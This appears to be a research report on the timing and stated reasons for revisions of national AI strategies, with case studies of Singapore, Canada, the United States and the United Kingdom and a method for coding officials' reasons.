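It is also unclear how many of the 74 texts are updates. Faveri and Bhasin began with 95 countries, found ten whose documents they could not get, and excluded 11 strategies that were not in English. That leaves 74, which would be correct if each country supplied only one text. But they say that they included updates, and they discuss Canada's 2022 update. Their appendix also marks 20 countries, not 11, as having strategies in other languages. Excluding those 20 from the 83 countries whose documents they could get would leave 63, so 11 of the 74 texts could be updates. The sample therefore contains somewhere between a few and about a dozen updates, which is too wide a range to calculate a revision rate.

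*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) summarises earlier work that places a first wave of adoption in 2017, with Canada and China, and a second in 2018–2020, when strategies took up ethics, the workforce and public services. These waves don't show how soon governments revise their strategies.

### Revisions outside the European Union

Egypt's communications minister announced the launch of a second edition of the national AI strategy on 9 December 2024, and the National Council for Artificial Intelligence issued it on 22 January 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Council for Artificial Intelligence unveiled second edition of National AI Strategy*. The first edition dates from 2021, so counting by calendar year, the interval is four years to the date of issue or three to the announcement.

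Singapore revised its national AI strategy after four years (2019 to 2023), Canada after five (2017 to 2022) and the Philippines after three (2021 to 2024). Britain took four years if its 2021 strategy counts as the first and its 2025 action plan as the first revision. These intervals average four years, close to the average for EU countries that had revised their strategies. Both averages are misleading because they include only countries known to have revised, and nobody has assembled a matching list of governments that did not.

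A few governments have revised their strategies more than once. The second revision came sooner than the first in Singapore and Canada but later in Estonia, and three countries are too few to show a general pattern. Singapore replaced its first strategy after four years and refreshed the second after two and a half. Canada updated its strategy after five years, in 2022, and Prime Minister Mark Carney unveiled a new one four years later, on 4 June 2026, according to The Canadian Press. Estonia's interval grew from two years to three.

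EU governments may not be typical either. When the European Commission reviewed the Coordinated Plan in 2021, it asked member states to review their national strategies and update them as necessary. Most governments outside the EU have had no such request from a body that also offers funding. If the request prompted revisions, the EU figures overstate how often governments elsewhere revise their strategies.

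### Strategies without a successor

The Kaplan-Meier estimate sorts strategies into revised and not yet revised, but some will never be revised because the government has moved on.

Latvia's strategy dates from 2020. The OECD's table marks it "considered outdated", with a note that AI still has a significant role in the country's Digital Transformation Guidelines for 2021–2027. The text of the same chapter lists Latvia among the countries updating their strategies. Both may be true if officials had stopped using the old document and begun work on another. Faveri and Bhasin list Latvia among the countries that have a strategy whose text they could not obtain. A Latvian company that wants to know the government's current plans for AI would do best to read the digital guidelines.

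The Netherlands published its Strategic Action Plan for Artificial Intelligence in 2019. From 2021 the government put its AI measures in broader documents: the Dutch Digitalisation Strategy (2021), a work agenda on "value-driven" digitalisation (2022) and the Digital Economy Strategy (2023). In January 2024 it published a vision on generative AI, one of the first in the EU. Dutch AI policy therefore changed almost every year, but the table above lists the country's strategy as unrevised for more than five years.

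Finland no longer has a separate AI strategy. The government integrated AI into its Digital Compass, a digital policy plan published in 2022 that runs to 2030. It monitors AI as part of digitalisation, without separate indicators.

Absorption also violates an assumption of the Kaplan-Meier method, which is that a strategy that leaves observation is as likely to be revised later as those that remain. A strategy that a government has dissolved into a digital plan can no longer be revised. Treating the Dutch strategy as leaving observation in 2021, when its absorption began, would lower the share of strategies unrevised after five years from 47 to 43 percent. This difference is small, but absorption changes what the figure means, because "unrevised" covers both strategies that officials still follow and ones they have abandoned.

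Portugal did the opposite and developed a separate AI agenda out of a broader digital strategy. The government's digital strategy of December 2024 listed a national AI agenda as one of its 16 initiatives, according to Portugal's Council of Ministers in *Resolução do Conselho de Ministros n.º 2/2026* (2026), and that initiative led to the agenda of January 2026. The Netherlands or Finland could bring back a separate AI strategy in the same way.

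### Errors from dates, languages and definitions

The OECD gives only the year of each strategy, so intervals calculated from its dates can be wrong by almost a year either way. Where months are known, the errors are mostly small. Ireland published its first strategy in July 2021, according to the OECD's country note, and its refresh in November 2024, an interval of three years and four months against a recorded three years. Hungary's first strategy came out in September 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Hungarian National AI Strategy for 2020-2030* (2020), and CMS dates the renewed one to 3 September 2025, so the recorded five years are right. Errors are larger for revisions in the first weeks of a year. Portugal's recorded interval is seven years, but it would be six if ministers had approved the agenda eight days earlier. For Poland, the OECD gives the year of publication, 2021. Using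 the year of adoption, 2020, changes the five-year estimate by less than one percentage point.

Limiting the sample to strategies in English has a modest effect within the EU. Removing the countries whose strategies Faveri and Bhasin mark as being in other languages, along with Latvia, leaves 17 member states and eight of the ten revisions, since Austria and Czechia drop out. The share of strategies still unrevised after four years is then 55 percent, against 62 percent for the full set, while the share after five years remains 47 percent. The effect could be larger outside Europe. A government may pay to translate its first strategy into English for investors but publish the update only in the national language, so an English-only sample would miss the revision.

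The largest disagreements come from differing definitions of a strategy. *Sweden's AI Strategy in five minutes* (Swedish Ministry of Finance, 2026) describes the February 2026 document as the country's first AI strategy to take a comprehensive approach, but the OECD lists a Swedish AI strategy from 2018. If the 2018 strategy was too narrow to count, Sweden had no strategy until 2026, the longest interval in the data disappears, and the share unrevised after five years falls to 43 percent. Faveri and Bhasin cite a Swedish strategy from 2024, but the OECD records none for that year.

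The Navigator lists Cyprus's strategy as published in 2019 and revised in 2020, which puts the first revision after one year rather than the six in the table. Using the Navigator's dates changes the result by the same amount.

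## The reasons governments give for revising

About half of the EU's member states told the OECD that generative AI had influenced recent updates to their national AI strategies. This is the closest any source comes to a direct survey of why governments revise their strategies. The timing is consistent with their answer, since first revisions in the EU became much more common in 2024. But officials usually give more than one reason, and the published reason may not be the one that prompted the revision.

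### What EU governments told the OECD

The OECD surveyed 27 governments online from July to October 2024, and all of them answered. Between September and December it interviewed officials from 23 of them to fill gaps and resolve inconsistencies in the written answers. Some governments wrote much more than others. Estonia has updated its strategy twice, more often than any other member state in the OECD's table, but it supplied too little information for a full country note.

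"About half" is a share of all 27 governments, including those that had no strategy or had never revised one, so it means 13 or 14 countries. The OECD's table lists updates from 2021 or later for only eight countries, and the OECD names another eight that were working on one. If the yes answers all came from these 16, generative AI mattered to more than four in five of them, and at least five of the governments that answered yes had not yet finished their updates.

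The survey's wording probably increased the number of governments that cited generative AI. The OECD asked whether a government had reviewed or updated its strategy since 2021, or planned to within a year, and left space for an explanation. It then asked whether "the rise of generative AI" had motivated the decision, the only motive it named. A government could answer yes even if generative AI was a minor consideration, while one that had revised mainly because of the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, had to bring that up itself.

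The OECD also describes the result in two ways, writing in its summary tables that generative AI "influenced" updates and in the main text that it "prompted" them. The difference matters for France, where generative AI clearly influenced policy but did not prompt the 2022 revision. That year, the government began the second phase of its strategy, turning from research towards the use of AI by businesses, especially small ones. In 2023 it added measures on generative AI, including calls for projects on the technology's building blocks.

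The OECD also mentions new regulation, changes in national priorities and lessons from carrying out the earlier strategy, but gives no figures for these reasons. It checked each country's note with that country's government, which removes factual mistakes but lets officials make their reasons look better. Ministries are unlikely to report embarrassing reasons, such as that people were ignoring the old strategy.

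### Six types of trigger

The reasons that officials give, in the EU and elsewhere, mostly fall into six types.

| Trigger | What counts |
|---|---|
| Capability change | AI systems can do more, or more people can use them, than when the government wrote the last version |
| New law | A statute requires a new plan, or changes what the plan has to cover |
| Expiring plan | The period or the budget of the old plan is running out |
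| Change of government | New leaders cancel or replace their predecessors' plan |
| Evaluation | A review of the old plan found something to change |
| Rivalry | Other countries are pulling ahead, or the government wants to depend on them less |

Governments cite changes in AI capabilities more readily than any other reason for revising. Ireland's Department of Enterprise, Trade and Employment wrote that its 2024 refresh took account of "significant developments in AI technology and regulation" since 2021. The Philippine Department of Trade and Industry announced in *DTI launches National AI Strategy Roadmap 2.0* (2024) that its second roadmap "incorporates recent technological advancements, including Generative AI". When Canada published its strategy in June 2026, the government described AI as "quickly changing how the world works", according to a Canadian Press paraphrase in the *Winnipeg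 Free Press*.

Irish officials were reacting to publicity as well as to what AI models could do. The step change they described was the arrival of a chat interface, and the minister's foreword refers to the "increase in awareness of AI" that followed. OpenAI had offered developers access to a large language model, GPT-3, since 2020, a year before Ireland published its first strategy. If Ireland is typical, governments may not revise their strategies after a large advance that the public does not notice.

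The other reason governments state openly is a new law. The Irish minister wrote that the refresh was "mindful in particular of the implementation of the EU AI Act", and Irish Legal News' *National AI strategy refreshed for first time* gave ChatGPT and the Act as the two developments behind it. The strategy's actions suggest that the Act mattered at least as much as ChatGPT. The first of the eleven actions the department highlights is to implement the Act well, and another is to set up a regulatory sandbox, a supervised space for testing AI products, which the Act requires of every member state. Only one action, to commission a study, mentions generative AI by name.

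The Philippine law had little to do with advances in AI. When the Department of Trade and Industry launched the roadmap, it said it was acting "under the mandate of" the Tatak Pinoy (Proudly Filipino) Act (*DTI drives AI innovation with National Roadmap 2.0 and CAIR launch*, 2024). The roadmap also had to fit the country's industrial strategy. According to the OECD's entry, the consultation behind it ran from 2019 to July 2024, so it began before the first roadmap and more than two years before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI changed what the government put in the new roadmap, but it can't have started the process.

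New laws and new AI capabilities are also hard to separate as reasons for revision. EU legislators agreed on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models in 2023, after ChatGPT had made such models a political issue, so a government that revises its strategy because of the Act may be reacting indirectly to generative AI. Poland's digital ministry cited both technology and regulation as reasons for its new draft, and a researcher classifying those reasons has no good way to rank them.

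Governments seldom cite a plan's approaching end date as a reason to replace it, and the evidence that end dates prompt revisions comes mostly from the plans' titles and dates. Slovenia adopted a programme to promote AI "by 2025", and by the end of 2024 the government was updating it and extending it to 2026. France's first phase ran from 2018 to 2022 and its second from 2022 to 2025. An end date can explain why officials start work in a particular year, but not why they change one policy and keep another.

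New ministers have even less reason to write in a strategy that they are revising it because they won an election. The American revocation of January 2025 was unusually open about this. Spain is a more typical case. The business newspaper El Cronista reported in *El Gobierno invertirá 1500 millones en el desarrollo de inteligencia artificial* that the government had approved a €500 million AI strategy for 2023–2026 in the previous legislature. The strategy of May 2024 provided €1.5 billion for 2024 and 2025. Officials say in its introduction that it reinforces the 2020 strategy, and they leave out the one for 2023–2026.

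Evaluations tend to coincide with changes in AI capabilities. Ireland published a progress report on its first strategy before it wrote the refresh. In a passage quoted in Newstalk's *Demystifying and building trust in AI is vital for Government*, officials also pointed to how fast AI had been changing, especially after generative models became available to the public. A researcher classifying the reasons for revision could reasonably count Ireland's as evaluation, capability change or both. Hungary renewed its strategy in 2025, but *Hungary and AI* (2025) found that the government had not carried out the reviews due every two years since 2020, so those reviews cannot have prompted the revision.

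Rivalry is more prominent in the newest strategies. *The new anatomy of AI and digital power* (2026), from the Bennett School, a policy institute at Cambridge, describes middle-sized powers such as South Korea and the United Kingdom turning to "sovereign AI", which means building data centres, models and applications at home. Canada's 2026 strategy fits that description. Global Government Forum identifies technological sovereignty and public trust as the strategy's focus, and Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026) lists a public AI supercomputer and "sovereign compute and cloud infrastructure" among its plans. But the strategy also has ordinary economic goals. It aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034 and to create 250,000 jobs.

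Rivalry counts as the reason for a revision only where officials connect the new version to something another country did, or to a dependence that has become a problem. In August 2026 the Israeli government adopted the aim of becoming a "global artificial intelligence power", according to the National AI Directorate's *Israel Launches National AI Action Plan* (2026). That aim alone does not show that rivalry prompted a revision, because ministers could have written the same words in a first strategy in 2018.

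### How to code one document

The *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024*, from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2024), is a good document to practise on because it explains at some length why it was written. The coder assigns one of three codes to each relevant passage in the introduction. A *stated reason* is an event that officials link to the decision to revise. *Context* is an event or a problem that they discuss without making that link. A *goal* is something that they want the new strategy to achieve. The table applies these codes to the introduction.

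| Trigger | What officials wrote | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Capability change | AI's development had been *vertiginosa* (dizzying), with a notable leap in computing capacity since 2020 and ever more powerful foundation models in prospect | Stated reason |
| New law | Europe had approved a legal framework for AI, and Spain's new supervisory agency would help to apply it | Context |
| Expiring plan | Nothing | Absent |
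| Change of government | Nothing | Absent |
| Evaluation | The government needed to refocus some parts of the 2020 strategy and find synergies between its projects, but officials cited no evaluation | Context |
| Rivalry | Spain should be at the forefront of a disruptive technology | Goal |
| None of the six | AI offered an economic opportunity, and the government had therefore decided to reinforce and speed up its strategy | Stated reason |

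For Spain, capability change is the only one of the six triggers that passes the strict test. If any mention were enough, a coder would also record a new law, an evaluation and rivalry, for a total of four. Two researchers could read the same text and report very different numbers of reasons, so a count of triggers means little without the coding rule used.

The last row shows a gap in the typology. When Spanish officials presented the decision, they cited the economic opportunity first and then the speed of technical change. The opportunity was not an event and had existed for years, so it cannot explain why Spain revised its strategy in 2024 rather than 2022. It should still go on the coding sheet, because many governments will give it as a reason.

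Other official texts help to check the coding of Spain's 2024 strategy. La Moncloa's *Estrategia de Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), the prime minister's office's presentation to the press, includes a slide headed "why an AI Strategy 2024". The slide gives three reasons, which are the rapid evolution of AI, evidence that AI benefits the economy, and the importance of ethical and transparent AI. This supports the coding of capability change and economic opportunity. The slide does not mention the AI Act. The press release, *The Government approves the Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2024* (2024) from Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation, presents the strategy as a continuation of the government's earlier work.

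The coder should record the circumstances on a separate sheet. For Spain, these include the previous legislature's AI strategy and the source of the €1.5 billion. The money came mainly from European funds, and the government planned to use it within two years. A ministry with money to commit by a deadline has a reason to publish a plan quickly, whatever AI systems can do. This may have been a factor in Spain, but nobody has shown that it was.

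### What changes from one version to the next

Comparing the old and new versions of a strategy is one way to check the reasons officials give for revising it. If a change in AI capabilities prompted the revision, the new version should differ from the old one on the subjects that the change affects, such as safety, computing power and skills. Few researchers have compared strategies for this purpose.

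Roxana Radu, who studies digital policy at the University of Oxford, asked what had changed since the first national AI strategies and how the newer ones responded to developments in AI. *The second generation of national AI strategies* (Radu, August 2024) lists eight governments that published updated strategies or action plans between 2020 and 2022: Australia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

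When Radu gave the talk announced in the Geneva Graduate Institute's *AI governance pathways* in March 2025, the sample had six countries and covered 2020 to 2024. The published chapter (Radu 2026), in *AI governance pathways*, covers four countries and the years 2020 to 2023. Radu found that all four governments preferred soft law, meaning guidance and principles without legal force, favoured innovation, and wanted the whole of government to work on AI. Their views on international rules were also becoming more alike. These findings show how far the four countries agree in their second strategies, but not how much each government changed its views after the first.

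*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. It covers strategies that 25 countries issued between January 2018 and June 2025, and found that an approach favouring innovation still dominated. Generative AI arrived in the middle of that period but does not seem to have changed most governments' general outlook. It may have changed particular measures, which a comparison of general outlooks would miss.

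Antoine and Chalmers, in *How countries write their AI futures* (2026), analysed more countries but only one version of each country's strategy. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries, taken from x.Machina, the AI policy database they co-founded, on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. Based on their scores, the countries fell into four groups that do not match the usual American, European and Chinese models. China is grouped with India and Japan, for example, and the United States with Bangladesh and Brazil.

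The study cannot measure revision, because Antoine and Chalmers did not score older versions of the strategies. Their results also depend on which document they choose for each country. They scored the American action plan of 2025, and they note that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have put the country elsewhere on their map. That difference would not prove that American priorities had changed in between, because the recommendations are shorter and have a different purpose. Their method would work for revisions if someone scored both versions of each strategy, but it would need more themes. None of the eight covers safety, computing power or what AI systems can do, which is where a response to new capabilities should appear.

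Faveri and Bhasin come closest to describing how the plans changed. They write that second-generation plans give more weight to access to computing power, sovereign data, safety frameworks and the supply of talent, while keeping the older emphasis on innovation and growth. They link this to rising geopolitical and economic tension as well as to the technology, but they do not count how many plans changed in each respect.

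The OECD also found a shift in the EU from research towards adoption. The French government moved from research excellence to spreading AI through the economy, Denmark now emphasises AI in the public sector, and Ireland wants small firms to know more about the benefits of AI. The OECD attributes the shift to more mature research capacity and policy frameworks. Governments that had already built research centres would probably have turned to adoption even without ChatGPT, although ChatGPT made their case for it more persuasive.

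### Whether generative AI caused the second wave

Some people credit generative AI with a "second wave" of national AI strategies, meaning the revisions and replacements that followed the first ones. Radu's list of eight revisions is a simple test of this claim. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so a government that published a revision between 2020 and 2022 almost certainly wrote it without ChatGPT in mind. Three of the eight cases are doubtful. The OECD dates Denmark's revision to 2024, and Singapore published its second strategy in December 2023, so Radu may have counted smaller updates in those countries. The British strategy of 2021 is a revision only if the 2018 sector deal was a strategy. But Radu's list omits Germany's revision of 2020 and the French and Canadian revisions of 2022. Even without the doubtful cases, at least eight governments revised their strategies before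 ChatGPT was released.

Governments were therefore already revising their strategies before generative AI. Generative AI could have sped up the practice, since the age of the strategies explains only part of the jump in first revisions in the EU after 2023.

Within the EU, nobody can tell from the dates alone whether generative AI or the AI Act had more to do with the increase, because governments were responding to both at the same time. Countries outside the EU are more informative because the Act does not bind their governments. Singapore, the Philippines and Egypt all published second strategies between December 2023 and January 2025, and the Philippine trade department gave generative AI as a reason. This makes it more likely that generative AI had an effect apart from the Act's, but three revisions are weak evidence without a count of the governments that did not revise.

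The main gap in this evidence is the governments that did not revise their strategies. When ChatGPT came out, 19 EU countries had a strategy that they had never revised. By the end of 2024, six had revised it and 13 had not, although all 19 had seen the same chatbots and faced the same Act. Events that reach all countries at once can explain why revisions cluster in one year, but not why Ireland revised its strategy in 2024 and Belgium did not. That probably depends on things like staff, money, elections and whether a minister cares about AI, which officials rarely mention in a strategy. The OECD invited governments to explain their answer on updates, but it had no separate question for those that had left their strategy unchanged.

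## Five countries' revisions, step by step

Officials seldom mention elections or expiring funding in a strategy, but election dates and budgets are public, so readers can check a stated reason against them. Singapore, Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and China have left enough of a record to do this. The test for each revision is whether the government would have published it at about the same time if AI systems had not improved. Signs that it would have are work that began before the advance, or another event that fits the date, such as an election or the end of a budget. If a revision discusses things that no earlier system could do, the advance shaped its content but did not necessarily set its date.

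The table covers nine revisions. The gap is the time from the first public sign that work was planned or under way to publication, so it is only a rough measure of drafting time. Officials may have started earlier.

| Revision | First public sign | Published | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, second phase | Budget of April 2021 | 22 June 2022 | 14 months |
| United Kingdom, white paper on regulation | Promise of September 2021 | 29 March 2023 | 18 months |
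| United States, Biden's order | White House statement of 21 July 2023 | 30 October 2023 | 3 months |
| Singapore, second strategy | Minister's speech of 7 June 2023 | 4 December 2023 | 6 months |
| United Kingdom, action plan | Commission of 26 July 2024 | 13 January 2025 | 6 months |
| United States, action plan | Trump's order of 23 January 2025 | 23 July 2025 | 6 months |
| China, "AI Plus" | Premier's report of March 2024 | 26 August 2025 | 17 months |
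| Singapore, refresh | Budget speech of 12 February 2026 | 20 May 2026 | 3 months |
| Canada, "AI for All" | Consultation of October 2025 | 4 June 2026 | 8 months |

Five of the nine strategies took about six months or less to write, so most of the four or five years between revisions passes before anyone decides to start the next one.

### Singapore

Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, unveiled Singapore's first AI strategy at a financial technology conference on 13 November 2019, according to *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Unveiled* (2019), on the website of the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI). The government's Smart Nation office wrote the strategy. It allocated S$500 million to nine priority sectors, as Global Government Forum's *Singapore AI strategy signals launch of dedicated unit* (2019) reported, and created the National AI Office to run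 projects. Heng wanted Singapore to lead in developing and deploying AI by 2030, according to the Economic Development Board's *Singapore maps out route to becoming AI powerhouse*. The government replaced the strategy about six years before that target date.

The replacement came a year after ChatGPT. In June 2023 the digital minister, Josephine Teo, joked that a year earlier people might have mistaken ChatGPT for a dating app (Teo, *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence Conference*, 2023). She did not announce a new strategy, but the theme of her speech, "AI for the Public Good", became the new strategy's motto. Lawrence Wong, then deputy prime minister and finance minister, launched the strategy on 4 December.

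Wong (2023), in *Launch of Singapore's Second National AI Strategy*, said the government had updated its strategy because advances in AI, "especially in Generative AI", had greatly widened what was possible. Officials had consulted more than 300 experts and organisations. In their summary in the OECD's database, officials also cited competition and concern about the safety of large language models, whose workings nobody could fully inspect. A few companies and countries held most of the talent and resources, and other small states were moving quickly to attract both.

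ETHOS's *Strategising AI at the National Level* (2025), an article by two researchers from the Tony Blair Institute, describes Singapore's move from a focus on particular sectors to AI as an enabler across all of them. Officials called this going "from Projects to Systems". The government listed 15 actions for the next three to five years and promised to review them continually, according to MDDI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2 to uplift Singapore's social and economic potential* (2023). They included raising the number of AI practitioners to 15,000, more than three times as many as before, and building an "iconic" site where AI researchers and companies could work side by side. AGORA's *Singapore National AI Strategy 2.0* (2023), part of an American database of AI laws and policies, contains the text but labels the strategy "proposed" and "not yet enacted", although the government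 had adopted it at its launch.

Without generative AI, Singapore would probably not have replaced its strategy in 2023. The old strategy was not expiring, the country held no general election between 2020 and 2025, and ministers consistently gave the same reason for the change. The four-year-old plan might have been due for an update anyway, but updating it would not have required dropping its focus on a few flagship projects.

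The refresh of May 2026 is harder to attribute. In his budget speech on 12 February, Wong, by now prime minister, announced a National AI Council, which he chairs, as Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) reported. Its tasks include giving direction to the national strategy and commissioning "AI missions" in sectors with strong growth potential, according to the Government of Singapore's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026). On 20 May the digital ministry published new priorities for all ten parts of the strategy. Teo said the government was updating them "to better support the work of the Council".

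In the text itself, the Government of Singapore (2026) also pointed to the "striking" pace of capability development and the growing autonomy of AI agents. It added that most firms using AI were still experimenting and few had seen returns across the whole business. The priorities changed as follows.

| Part of the strategy | Aim in 2023 | Priority in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Attract AI centres of excellence to individual companies and some sectors | Transform four whole sectors, and help 10,000 smaller firms move beyond experiments |
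| Research | Update research plans and lead in selected areas | Cover the full range from basic to applied research |
| Community | Build one site for AI researchers and companies | Connect industry, government and research at home and abroad |
| Computing power | Secure more of it during a global shortage | Use it efficiently within limits on energy and land |
| Data | Make more datasets available | Get the right datasets to the four sectors |
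| Trust | Keep AI systems safe and update rules where needed | Add safeguards for autonomous systems in high-stakes sectors, and assess whether a general AI law is needed |

Several of these changes came from carrying out the earlier plan. By 2026, more than 70 companies had set up centres of excellence, so officials could move on to whole sectors. The shortage of computing power had also eased. The changes in the trust and research rows were more a response to what AI systems could now do.

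The government would probably have refreshed its strategy in 2026 even if AI agents had not arrived. The 2023 plan covered three to five years, so its term could end as early as December 2026, and the new Council needed its own priorities. Research funding followed a separate schedule. In January 2026 the government had updated its AI research plan, with more than S$1 billion for 2025 to 2030, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information. Officials could also respond to agents without a new strategy. They had issued a governance framework for agentic AI in January, four months before the refresh, and they updated it on the day the refresh came out.

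But the Council may be a response to better AI. In the budget speech, Wong called the use of AI and other new technologies a decisive factor for success and spoke of workers' fear of losing their jobs. If advances in AI led to the Council and the Council led to the refresh, then AI capabilities influenced the refresh indirectly.

Singapore launched all three versions at international conferences, so the exact dates depended on the conference schedule as well as the state of AI. A difference of a few months between Singapore and another country therefore means little.

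### Canada

Canada's first AI strategy was an item in the March 2017 federal budget. The government gave the research institute CIFAR C$125 million over five years, mainly to recruit and keep AI researchers at three institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. In the April 2021 budget, the government promised C$443.8 million over ten years for a second phase, which ministers launched on 22 June 2022 with new work on commercial use and technical standards.

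The second phase came five months before ChatGPT's release, so generative AI as the public knows it did not influence the decision. The first round of funding was ending, and the government had to renew it or let the programme close. Among the five countries, this is the clearest case of a revision prompted by the funding timetable.

After ChatGPT arrived, the Canadian government at first responded without revising the strategy. In April 2024 it announced a C$2.4 billion package, mostly for computing power, and in November it opened an AI safety institute. Its AI bill lapsed in January 2025. Mark Carney became prime minister that March, won an election in April, and in May appointed Evan Solomon as the country's first minister for AI.

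Solomon's department ran a 30-day consultation in October 2025 as part of what it called a national sprint. According to the Cultural Policy Hub, a research centre at OCAD University in Toronto that took part, the consultation drew more than 11,300 respondents, and the government had been collecting views since early that year. A task force of 28 experts also gave advice. Officials published a summary of the views in February 2026, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. Solomon had said the strategy would be ready by the end of 2025, but Carney launched it on 4 June 2026, five months late. The consultation took one of the eight months between its start and the launch, and the government spent the rest reading the answers, drafting the strategy and settling its contents internally.

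Government of Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) is a very different document from the research programme of 2017. The priority is now getting people and firms to use AI. Officials see low trust as one of the main obstacles, and they cite a survey in which Canada ranked 42nd of 47 countries for trust in AI systems. Besides its targets for jobs and adoption, the government plans:

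- C$700 million more to give smaller firms affordable computing power, and a supercomputer by 2031;
- a C$500 million fund for growing AI companies, through which the state may take shares in them;
- C$50 million for the AI safety institute, to track new risks and evaluate models;
- a certificate for trustworthy AI products;
- access to "trusted AI agents" for every student in higher education.

"AI for All" can be seen as either building on the 2017 strategy or replacing it. The AI Governance Tracker describes it as building on the older strategy, since CIFAR and the three institutes keep their roles. Judged by which document people now follow, it is closer to a replacement, because the national goals come from the new text. In Rieger (2026), *Is Canada's AI strategy a plan of action?*, the managing editor of the technology news site BetaKit wrote that it might feel overdue for Canada to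 "finally" have a national strategy to profit from AI and govern it. Canada had had a national AI strategy since 2017, but it was a plan for research, and the firms and workers who make up much of BetaKit's readership could easily have missed it.

Critics mostly complained about what the strategy left out. On launch day, a Canadian Press report carried by the Winnipeg Free Press noted the lack of timelines. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* (2026) reported that Conservatives and independent experts found the strategy "very short on details".

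The criticism is fair about actions and less so about outcomes. The government gives end dates for its main goals, 2031 for the new jobs and the supercomputer and 2034 for business adoption, but hardly any for the steps in between. None of the ten actions listed under protecting Canadians has a date, although they include new laws on privacy and online safety. One of the few exceptions is that the finance ministry is to explore, by the 2026 budget, incentives for reinvesting in AI start-ups. The job figure is also inconsistent. Officials promise "up to" 250,000 jobs on one page and project "over" 250,000 on another.

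The privacy law matters most here, because officials present trust as the condition for everything else. Rieger noted that the government had not yet tabled or outlined the law. Taylor Owen, a member of the task force, argued that writing the protections into the strategy would have shown that safety and rights were core to Canada's ambitions. Baker McKenzie was more favorable, writing that the strategy helps fill the gap left by the failed AI bill and that it expected the strategy to shape future laws.

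Canada's 2026 revision probably needed both better AI and a new government. Parts of the text respond to recent systems, since officials justify their safety measures by the "growing adoption of agentic AI". But the strategy came three and a half years after ChatGPT, and for more than two of those years the previous government spent money on AI without writing a new strategy. Expiring funds did not force a revision either, because the second phase had money until about 2031. In 2025 Canada gained a new prime minister and a new ministerial post whose holder needed a plan. Relations with the United States had also worsened. Solomon wrote in his foreword that Canada would strengthen its sovereignty "at a time when it is being deeply challenged", and a good part of the new spending goes to computing power under Canadian control.

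Officials acknowledged that the strategy would become outdated. They wrote that AI "is moving faster than any strategy can anticipate" and promised to keep reviewing the plan, but they set no review date.

### The United States

American presidents have made AI policy mainly through executive orders, which direct federal agencies and which a later president can revoke. President Trump signed the first such order on AI, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", on 11 February 2019. It told agencies to prioritize AI research, open more federal data and computing power to researchers, and draw up guidance on regulation. The order provided no new money. Congress later wrote much of this effort into law as the National AI Initiative, which has its own end date, and required officials to keep a separate research plan up to date.

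The change of president in 2021 did not lead to a new strategy, and President Biden left the 2019 order in place. In October 2022, eight weeks before the release of ChatGPT, the White House published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a set of non-binding principles about discrimination, privacy and unsafe systems.

Within a year of ChatGPT's release, the administration had gone much further. Vice-President Harris met the heads of leading AI companies in May 2023. On 21 July the White House announced voluntary safety commitments by seven companies and said it was developing an executive order. Biden signed it on 30 October, two days before the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The order gave agencies well over a hundred tasks and required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations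 and to share the results of their safety tests.

The civil rights and privacy parts of that order continue the work of the 2022 blueprint, so they would have existed without generative AI, but the reporting rule would not have. Nobody had publicly reported a training run of that size in 2023, and the government wanted to know about such models before they were released. Apart from the summit, there was no reason in the political calendar to issue an order that autumn. The change in capabilities explains both the date and much of the content of this revision, as it does for Singapore's second strategy.

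The revocation resulted from the election. The Republican platform of July 2024 called Biden's order dangerous and a hindrance to innovation, and promised to repeal it. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office, in a single order that cancelled 78 of Biden's executive actions on many subjects. On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors a week later. R1 cannot have caused the revocation, because the party had announced it six months earlier.

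On 23 January Trump ordered three advisers to write an action plan within 180 days. The White House science office asked the public for suggestions in February and received more than 10,000 comments by mid-March. The advisers published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on 23 July, one day after the deadline. One of the three, Michael Kratsios, had worked on the 2019 order in Trump's first term.

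The plan has more than 90 recommended actions under the headings of innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy. It calls for faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI systems to allies, and the removal of references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk. The advisers still shared some of Biden's concerns. They wanted federal experts to test the most capable models for national security risks, and they recommended more research on understanding and controlling AI systems. They also wanted officials to check Chinese models for censorship, a proposal that DeepSeek's success had made more urgent.

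The order set a July deadline for the 2025 plan, so the plan would have come then without any new AI system. AI capabilities did influence its contents. The same holds for the changes that followed. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme to use AI in science, and in December he signed an order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. The March 2026 recommendations to Congress continued the effort against such laws. These documents extend the action plan without replacing it, so they count as supplements.

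### The United Kingdom

In January 2021, an advisory council of outside experts recommended that the British government write a national AI strategy. The government announced in March that it would, and published the National AI Strategy in September as a ten-year plan. The strategy covered investment, the spread of AI through the economy, and governance. Ministers promised to publish a white paper, a formal statement of policy, on governance in early 2022.

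The white paper came out on 29 March 2023, more than a year late. In the meantime the country had had three prime ministers, and a new department for science and technology had taken over AI policy. Ministers decided against a new AI law. They asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and a right to contest decisions, to AI in their own fields.

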